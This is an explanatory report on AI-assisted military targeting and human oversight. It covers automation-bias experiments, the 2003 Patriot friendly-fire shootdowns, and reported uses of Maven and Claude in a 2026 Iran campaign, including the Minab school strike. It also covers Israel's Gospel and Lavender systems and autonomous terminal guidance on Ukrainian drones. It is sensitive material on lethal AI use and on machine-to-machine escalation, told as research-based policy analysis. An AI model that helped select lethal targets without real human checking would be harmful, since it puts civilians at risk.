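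Here people have to make most of their judgments before the attack. The captain decides when to turn on the automatic mode, which directions it covers, and how fast and low an object must fly before the system treats it as a missile. Good settings make the system less likely to shoot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft. Leaving it on automatic is much less risky in the open sea with no flights nearby than beneath a busy air route.

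Drone defence can combine short warning with more targets than operators can check. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes more than eight minutes to cover the same 25 kilometres, which is enough time for a person to look at it and decide. But Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, according to CSIS, or about 170 a day. If 170 drones entered one operator's area within an hour, the operator would have about 21 seconds for each. Extra operators would help here, though not against a fast missile.

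Missile defence deals with easily recognised targets, so its record is poor evidence that AI can safely choose targets in general. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into many more settings than earlier autonomous systems, which were more tightly limited. One of these new settings is choosing which house to bomb, where an officer often has hours to decide unless a superior or a growing queue of targets forces a faster decision.

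### Machines reacting to machines

Suppose two hostile navies patrol a strait with uncrewed armed boats. One boat's software turns it towards an unknown vessel to identify it. The other boat's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack and switches on its targeting radar. The first boat's software treats the radar signal as a hostile act and fires. If each step takes two seconds, the exchange is over in six, and both governments then have to decide whether they are at war.

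Better checking of targets wouldn't have prevented this. Each program identified the other boat correctly and followed its rules. The mistake was to start fighting, which is a decision for governments and senior commanders. A supervisor could switch off their own side's boats, but without knowing whether the other side would stop too.

Financial markets have had a similar problem. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated selling helped drive down American share prices within minutes, and an automatic five-second pause in trading of one important futures contract gave the market a chance to recover. The exchange could impose that pause on every trader, but nobody can impose one on two enemies, so each has to build delays into its own systems and accept the risk that the other has not.

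For now this danger is mostly a forecast. A Council on Foreign Relations panel could not point to a true AI-enabled drone swarm anywhere in the world. In Ukraine, one operator might control five drones, perhaps as many as ten. People still give most of the orders, so an exchange between two sides usually moves at human speed. That will change if both sides remove the operator to gain a few seconds.

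### Which problem each reply answers

People who favour faster targeting have several replies to the critics. The table shows how far each one goes.

| Reply | Too many nominations | Too few seconds | Machines reacting to machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve classes of target in advance | Only for easily recognised targets away from civilians | Yes | No, unless the approval also limits how the weapon may respond |
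| Add reviewers | Yes, if they are trained and have their own evidence | No for fast missiles; partly for slow drones | No |
| Use the time AI saves elsewhere | Yes, if the number of targets grows more slowly than the time saved | Slightly | No |
| Accept less checking, because slowness also costs lives | For targets that are about to move or fire | Yes | No, it makes the problem worse |

Approving a class of targets in advance suits a ship under missile attack. It would also clear the backlog of launcher nominations, but only by removing the check on each one. A commander who approves "all missile launchers" in advance also approves every crane lorry that the software mislabels as a launcher.

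Adding reviewers is the most direct way to reduce the backlog. For a military as large as that of the United States, 190 people is not many, but it is hard to find people with the right training. Shanahan thought Central Command probably had too few targeting experts and said the United States doesn't have enough anywhere. New reviewers also need evidence to review. If each of 1,000 nominations a day needs ten minutes of video from a second drone, about seven drones have to be over the area at all times, doing nothing else.

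The argument about saved time starts from Drew Cukor's recollection that his people once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software did all the gathering, they would have 600 minutes, about 33 times as much. With ten times as many targets, each would still get more than three times its original attention. But if language models increased the number of targets another fivefold, to 50 times the original, each would get about a third less attention than it did originally. These figures hold only if the number of staff stays the same. A force that also cuts its staff will use up the saved time much sooner.

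Saved time therefore improves checking only if commanders use it for checking. Shanahan said he used to argue that automation would give targeting staff more time to review, but he was no longer sure, because the pressure to do more had become so intense. He still thought AI could help as a second or third check, for example by flagging that a public map shows a school at the location of a proposed target. Such checks are probably the most promising use of AI for a force with too many nominations, provided the checking software uses different data from the software that made the nomination.

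The danger of being slower than an enemy is a serious argument against slow checks. CSIS argues in its paper on software and autonomous weapons that human operators can't keep up with the volume of data or the pace of decisions in a war between large numbers of drones. It adds that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already fielding autonomous systems and learning from their use. If an enemy launcher will fire in four minutes, spending half an hour on a check means letting it fire, and people may die.

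Many targets, such as bridges and ammunition depots, will usually be in the same place in half an hour, so the enemy gains little from a careful check. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that judgment can become merely procedural when recommendations come faster than people can question them, or when a force starts to equate success with speed and scale. A commander could avoid some of this by sorting proposed targets by how soon the chance to strike will pass, and allowing short checks only for the urgent ones.

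Acting on the same argument about enemy speed increases the danger of machines reacting to machines. If each side removes a human check to save time because it fears the other already has, both end up with systems that can start a battle in seconds, and neither gains an advantage.

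## How well do people catch a machine's errors?

Extra time and independent evidence help only if reviewers disagree with the software when it is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people do this, and the US Army learned about the problem in 2003, when its Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. People reject good advice too, so the evidence doesn't show that they approve whatever a computer proposes. They also attack the wrong people when no computer has misled them.

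### Experiments on students and the public

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described operators who used a computer's output as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning they took it as a shortcut and stopped looking for themselves. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick compared student volunteers who did a simulated flight task using a very reliable but imperfect computer aid with others who had no aid. The students without the aid monitored better.

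Students with the aid made errors of omission, missing events that it did not flag, and errors of commission, following its advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it. An analyst would make an error of omission by overlooking a bus full of civilians that the software hasn't marked, and an error of commission by approving a strike on a crane lorry that the software has labelled as a launcher.

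In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a military task but tested the general public. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile.

After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds in which the aircraft were partly hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either well tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

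People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. How often they changed it on AI advice depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

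These figures show how often people changed their minds, whether or not the change was a mistake. On average, participants got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

### Experiments on cadets and soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table's last three rows cover only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

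| Measure | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same error as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public sample to follow the AI into an error. Their training may explain this, but they were also better at the task, 72 percent of them were men compared with 43 percent of the public sample, and they took the survey three years later. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI, but they accept that they can't prove training caused it.

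Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as well tested, in 8.5 percent of rounds compared with 4.6 percent. The "well tested" source was wrong just as often in this experiment, so the extra trust was misplaced. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see it as well judged, which it would have been if the testing had made the advice more accurate. An officer who trusts software because it passed its tests can make the same mistake when conditions in the war differ from those in the tests.

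The paper treats the table's last row as a measure of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. It concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The figures probably exaggerate the difference. If about half of the AI's advice was right, people did not switch in roughly nine out of ten of the rounds with right advice, and many of them must already have had the right answer.

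Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested 81 trainee officers in Australia in 2024. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger holding a weapon, a phone or a camera appeared near friendly troops, and decided with a mouse click whether to shoot. The screen showed a correct AI label, an incorrect one or none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions, even after the researchers blurred the footage for the last 27 participants.

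The trainees also made serious errors. The researchers' model estimates that, when the label was wrong, trainees would shoot a stranger in military clothing who held an oddly shaped camera 68 percent of the time in clear footage and 80 percent of the time in blurred footage. Correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions. The shooting estimates conflict with Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues' statement that participants tended to hesitate before shooting.

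The Australian result is weak evidence of how well people would catch a good AI system's errors in a hurried battle. About half of the labels were wrong, and many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake. Some also found the clips too slow to feel urgent.

The largest military sample comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human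 intelligence officers than from the AI. More detailed information removed the difference.

This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers always defer to AI, although Shereshevsky warns that it comes from a single study with clear limitations. But soldiers can approve fewer AI targets without being better at spotting the wrong ones. A reviewer who refuses one AI target in five at random is as likely to refuse a correct target as an incorrect one. And if human analysts are no more accurate than the software, it is a mistake to trust them more.

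### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. A person must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They did, killing both men on board the jet.

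*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports that the inquiry found many causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace. They also lacked the codes for a simpler type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

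The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. FlightGlobal, drawing on a US Central Command report, said the crew were newly trained and were watching up to 50 radar tracks.

Commanders responded by adding a human check. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone had taken a second look. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this check failed.

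Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor found no missile, homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do. He had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode.

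The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Department of Defense, found that the Patriot did well against its intended targets. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and almost certainly succeeded every time. But 18 percent of its engagements were against the two friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

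Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two errors amount to roughly one for every 20,000 flights. These rare errors made up a large share of the shots because there were very few real targets, as on the road with 1,000 lorries. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control and for repairs to the encrypted IFF system, which had already performed poorly in many exercises.

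### The Navy's more sceptical approach

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both have a similar range of modes, from manual identification to automatic fire. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. In the Navy, several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and a 1991 training manual warns them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may be faulty. The study concludes that an organisation's rules and training shape how far its people trust a machine.

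An Aegis crew has also made a mistake when the system was right. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe this as rejecting the machine's output. According to the 2024 study, the crew didn't seem to recognise the information, which would make the mistake a misreading under stress rather than distrust.

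The comparison between the two services is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because the crews faced different threats in different places and the Navy manual, which appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, may reflect its lessons. Still, the Army's experience supports the point about training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

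### Why people miss the machine's errors

People check less carefully when errors are rare. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported in a 2016 review, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. After the Patriot shootdowns, an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

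Suppose a reviewer checks 60 nominations an hour. If 10 percent are wrong, six errors come up every hour. If 0.1 percent are wrong, one comes up about every 17 hours, which is longer than most shifts. The more accurate software is still safer. Even if a reviewer catches 80 percent of the first system's errors, 2 percent of its nominations are errors that get through, compared with 0.1 percent for the second system without a reviewer. But the second system's reviewer may add almost nothing, even though officials count that person as a safeguard.

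The West Point and Australian experiments barely test this problem, because their AI was wrong about half the time. They may underestimate how much people would trust a system that had been right for weeks.

Explanations can make reviewers trust a system more without helping them tell its errors from its successes. Suppose a system nominates 100 targets, 10 of them wrongly, and reviewers approve 80 percent of right and wrong nominations alike. They approve 72 real targets and 8 wrong ones. If an explanation raises both approval rates to 95 percent, they approve about 86 real targets and between 9 and 10 wrong ones. A useful explanation would lead them to approve more of the real targets and fewer of the wrong ones.

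A 2025 review that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite found that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can lead to misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This could be a serious problem with language models, which can produce fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Neither the West Point nor the Australian experiment tested advice from a language model.

Refusing a machine's advice can also put the person who refuses at risk. If the Tornado had really been an anti-radiation missile, a Patriot crew that held its fire might have died. An analyst may have to explain why he rejected a real launcher that later killed friendly troops, but he can blame the software if he approves a wrong target. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry that soldiers who can blame their technology will take less care.

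The evidence that blame pushes people towards approval is mixed. Psychologists have found that people usually blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, which should make it easier to refuse a strike. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Army board also blamed the officer who had failed to override the machine. Commanders can make refusal easier or harder by how they treat honest refusals that turn out to be wrong.

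### Human error without AI

Comparing AI-assisted targeting with a perfect human would be unfair, because people make targeting errors too. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that every input had pointed the same way.

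On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike team had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours because it believed the driver was planning an attack for Islamic State. The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no violation of the law of war and blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

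Both cases suggest that automation bias is partly an ordinary human weakness that starts with a machine's output. The team in Kabul had hours of video, far more than the minute or so that critics of AI targeting worry about, but used it to reinforce a mistaken belief. Ramos thinks that software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009, but opposes letting a machine decide whether to kill.

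Such cases don't show how often people make these mistakes, because nobody counts the decisions that went well. Britain's "at least as good" comparison requires that error rate.

### Training, screen design and second opinions

The West Point results give some support for training people to catch errors, and the Army tried this after 2003. Patriot trainees now practise with incidents like the two shootdowns and learn to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training had not become substantially longer and was still too short for such a complex job. After 35 years of work on the system, Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon.

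In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to change their answers on its advice. If that holds for soldiers, a one-day introduction to AI might be worse than no course at all, because it could leave them more trusting. Practice with software that makes realistic mistakes seems a better use of the time than general lessons about AI.

The 2025 review found that the most effective screen designs prompt people to question the machine's output and check it independently. The aircraft experiments suggest one way to do this, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Maven shows its yellow box on the image from the start, but software could hide the box until the analyst had made a judgment. That would add a few seconds per image, and it would work only for confirming a target, because the software still has to point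 analysts to the right image. The benefit is plausible but unproven, because the experiments did not compare this order with showing the advice first.

The F/A-18 case shows a simpler design problem. The officer needed to know that "ready" meant "fire" while the batteries were in automatic mode. A warning on the screen might have prevented the shootdown while adding almost no delay.

Adding a second reviewer is the remedy with the least experimental support. Commanders added a second look after the Tornado shootdown, but the F/A-18 was still shot down. In Ramos's platoon, several sources agreed and were all wrong, perhaps because the radio intercepts had led everyone to expect the enemy. After the Kabul strike, Said recommended giving someone in the strike cell the job of challenging its assumptions. That seems more useful than having another person confirm the target, but the West Point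 and Australian experiments didn't test it, because their participants decided alone. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that future experiments study teams.

The firmest remedy in 2003 was the Air Force's ban on Patriot units firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The units shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war. But Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively took the Patriot out of action. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriot needed to stop.

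None of these studies shows that a remedy works at wartime pace. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session lasted about 20. A realistic test would plant errors in the work of targeting teams over full shifts and compare how many they caught in the first hour and in the last. Armed forces already have the teams, software and exercises needed to run it.

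## What happened when these safeguards were used in war?

Armed forces have not published a test like that, so the nearest substitute is the record of recent wars. Much of that record consists of leaks, anonymous testimony and official denials. The most evidence comes from the American campaign against Iran in 2026, Israel's war in Gaza since 2023, and the drone war in Ukraine.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

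On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, in a campaign Washington named Operation Epic Fury. American officials have been fairly open about using AI in it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Department of Defense's AI chief, told a Palantir conference on 12 March that Maven had supplied the common picture of the battlefield and proposed units, attack routes and munitions for the strikes.

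Claude's role is less certain because the evidence comes mostly from press reports. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that Maven had suggested targets, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance, and that pairing it with Claude had sped up the campaign (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents.

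Reports also use the figure 1,000 for different things. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. NOTUS wrote that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in that time, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if both target counts are right, the targets Claude suggested and those US forces hit may only partly overlap.

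Many of the first day's targets were probably identified before the software existed. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had spent decades developing targets for a possible war with Iran. By 11 March US forces had hit 5,500 targets, averaging about 410 a day after the first day. The pace would slow in this way if they began with a long list of fixed sites and then had to find new ones, although bad weather or tired crews could have the same effect.

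### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian officials say the attack killed more than 150 people, including around 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media have given higher totals. Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the Post identified a Tomahawk cruise missile striking a building near the school. Bellingcat, which investigates conflicts from public footage, also identified a Tomahawk, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has them. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

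The missile apparently hit its intended target. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* concludes that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 other structures in a neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. The failure therefore came before the launch, when somebody chose the building or failed to remove it from the target list.

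The school had once been part of the Guards' naval base. Satellite images show that walls had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible by 2017. An American intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site in a 2019 note that nobody saw, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. Investigators also blamed computer systems that did not exchange information.

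The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the American database of potential targets. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for this site was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff, and that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts.

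Officials apparently had one more chance to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that the department's target-development software contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for reasons of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the sources said that ignoring the warnings directly contributed to the strike. If they are right, people disregarded a correct warning from a machine, which is close to the opposite of automation bias.

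Such a warning is easy to disregard if it appears on most of the targets. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets carry a warning about old intelligence, and 3 of those 600 have become civilian sites, such as schools or clinics. Reviewers who follow up every warning will do 199 fruitless checks for each civilian site they find. They will be tempted to click past the warnings, especially if the software lets them approve a target while a warning is still showing.

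But following up the alerts would have been feasible. At half an hour each, 600 checks take 300 hours of work, and the Israeli military says that it and the Americans spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. The usual argument for a hurried check, that the target will escape or fire first, doesn't apply to Minab, because a school building can't move and the United States chose the day the war began.

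### What people checked, and whether AI was to blame

American procedure is supposed to give human reviewers several chances to stop a strike like this one. Someone nominates the target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it. Former military officials told Albergotti that reviewers also recheck planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can request a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images.

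It is not publicly known whether anyone requested that comparison for the school, or who approved the strike. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that the speed and scale of the operation may have prevented updated vetting of older targets. If the file described the building as a naval facility, a legal adviser might have reviewed the target carefully on that basis and still missed the error.

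Public accounts disagree on what American planners thought the building was. Most describe an old entry for a naval base. One of the Post's sources said the building had been identified as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports the mission's finding that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there and failed to verify it adequately. These accounts could be consistent if planners had a fresh report about the commander and an old entry for the building, but no public evidence connects the two. A single log entry with the target's description, its sources and their dates could settle the question.

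Albergotti's sources blame human analysts for the error, not AI. They say the analysts failed to recognise changes in satellite images and missed public information about the school, which Reuters found even in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. That is plausible for software that compares images from different years, or for a language model asked to search the web for each address. It is much less plausible for a model that summarises an internal database, because the summary would repeat the old entry.

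Albergotti's article also came out in March, months before the reports of ignored alerts. The Department of Defense was then examining whether Maven had played a part, according to Democracy Now!, and no published finding has settled the question. AI could have contributed without choosing the school. Maven might have taken coordinates from the old entry and given them a high priority, or the pace that AI made possible might have led commanders to skip re-vetting. The second possibility has somewhat better evidence, because it matches what the sources said about vetting and "expediency". But commanders in a hurry skipped checks long before they had AI, so the sources' account is not strong evidence that AI was to blame.

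Of the three safeguards, human approval was the most relevant to this strike. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons and probably not target databases, so it would not have required anyone to check whether the entry was current. An ordinary accuracy test of Maven's image recognition would not have found the problem either, because the software could recognise the building correctly while the database was wrong about who used it. The principle that AI should be "traceable" is more relevant because it calls for auditable data sources, but an audit helps only if somebody acts on it before the strike.

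The law of war is stricter than any of these policies, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the United States' use of outdated intelligence shows that it failed to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Its report is not legally binding. If CNN's sources are right, the alerts support the claim that somebody knew of the risk, but they don't show that anyone saw an alert for this particular building.

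American officials have denied parts of this account and not addressed others. President Trump first suggested, without evidence, that Iran might have fired the missile, and in June he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Iran of launching missiles from schools, but the UN mission found no evidence of military use at this one. In the statements that Gulf News reported, the White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report without addressing how the school got on the list.

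### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

In Gaza, the main allegation is that Israeli officers almost automatically approved the people AI nominated as targets. Israel went to war there after Hamas attacked it on 7 October 2023. Its military has confirmed using an AI system called the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023 the military said on its website that the system helped to "produce targets at a fast pace".

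Before the 2023 war, Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January of that year, said that it used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the 2021 fighting the new system produced 100 a day, and that forces attacked about half of them. By its own count, the military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day. It did not say how many of these the Gospel had proposed.

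A second system, Lavender, nominates people as targets. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published their testimony in April 2024, and the Guardian reported it the same day.

The officers said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that about 90 percent were linked to armed groups. Commanders then let officers adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person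 was a man, because the armed groups have no female fighters.

If the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 people, the list wrongly included about 3,700. Israeli forces did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not the number of people they killed by mistake. The true error rate could have been different, since a sample of 300 people with 30 errors is consistent with a rate of roughly 7 to 14 percent. The officers also said that the list grew or shrank depending on where commanders set the threshold, so a test at one threshold is weak evidence of the error rate at a lower one.

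The 20-second check would have caught few of these errors. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Many of them would have been men, and even good evidence that a target was male did not show that he was a militant.

The Israeli military denied much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

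This dispute is partly about wording, because a database that combines several sources can also produce a score. In February 2023 the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described at Tel Aviv University how software used known militants as examples to find similar people. The officer said that people still made the decisions, but the description of the software makes the military's denial look rather narrow.

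The more important disagreement is over what analysts did in practice. The directives cannot resolve it, and the accounts of six anonymous officers cannot show how analysts worked across the whole force. In the replica experiments, Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes based on the AI's information, which is some evidence against the claim that officers approved everything. But those personnel were not working under wartime orders to produce more targets.

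Later reporting supports parts of the testimony. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each put up to 20 civilians at risk. Abraham's sources had described a similar limit, of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said it had continued to follow the law. The Washington Post reported the same month that senior Israeli officers had long argued over the quality of AI-gathered intelligence and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny. Neither report confirms the 20-second figure.

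In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that in May a classified Israeli database had listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about 17 percent of the dead. The military disputed the figures. Even if they are right, they are little help in judging Lavender's accuracy, because a family killed beside a correctly identified fighter and a man killed because he was wrongly nominated as a target both count as civilian deaths.

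The safeguards here were the military's own directives, human approval and, if the testimony is accurate, a test. How commanders used the test is the most worrying part of the account. They learned that about one nomination in ten was wrong, which is a good reason to check every nomination, but they treated it as permission to check less.

### Drones that attack without a link in Ukraine

In Ukraine, human control of small attack drones often fails because the radio link is lost. Operators steer the drones by live video, and jamming can cut the link in the last few hundred metres before the target. Both sides have responded with terminal guidance, in which the operator marks a vehicle on the screen and software on the drone then follows it by camera. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the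 midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need between one and two drones per hit instead of about seven.

Software can follow a vehicle that a person has marked much more easily than it can find one by itself. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, said in an interview that automatic targeting picks up less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

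The same article cites Department of Defense data, which Bloomberg first published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures may be out of date, and they measure whether the software recognises an object, not whether an attack on it would be lawful. They still help explain why Ukrainian developers have been cautious about letting drones choose targets.

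If a drone loses its link after the operator has chosen the vehicle, the attack can still meet a rule that a person must approve each attack, but not a rule that a person must be able to stop it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and nobody can call it back. Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, and it may be in the air for longer. Over that distance, terminal guidance seems no worse than weapons armies have used for a century, and it is probably more accurate. If the link fails two kilometres out, the drone flies alone for 72 seconds, which leaves more time for a bus to pull up beside the target or for the target's crew to surrender.

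The drone's programming for the moment when it loses its link, or loses sight of the target, matters more than the number of seconds.

| What the drone does without a link | Did a person choose what it hits? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Flies home or crashes | It hits no target | The enemy vehicle escapes |
| Follows the marked vehicle | Yes | Civilians arrive, or the crew surrenders |
| Switches to a similar vehicle if it loses the first | Only the type | It hits a vehicle that nobody has looked at |
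| Searches an area for targets | Only the type and the area | The same, for longer and over more ground |

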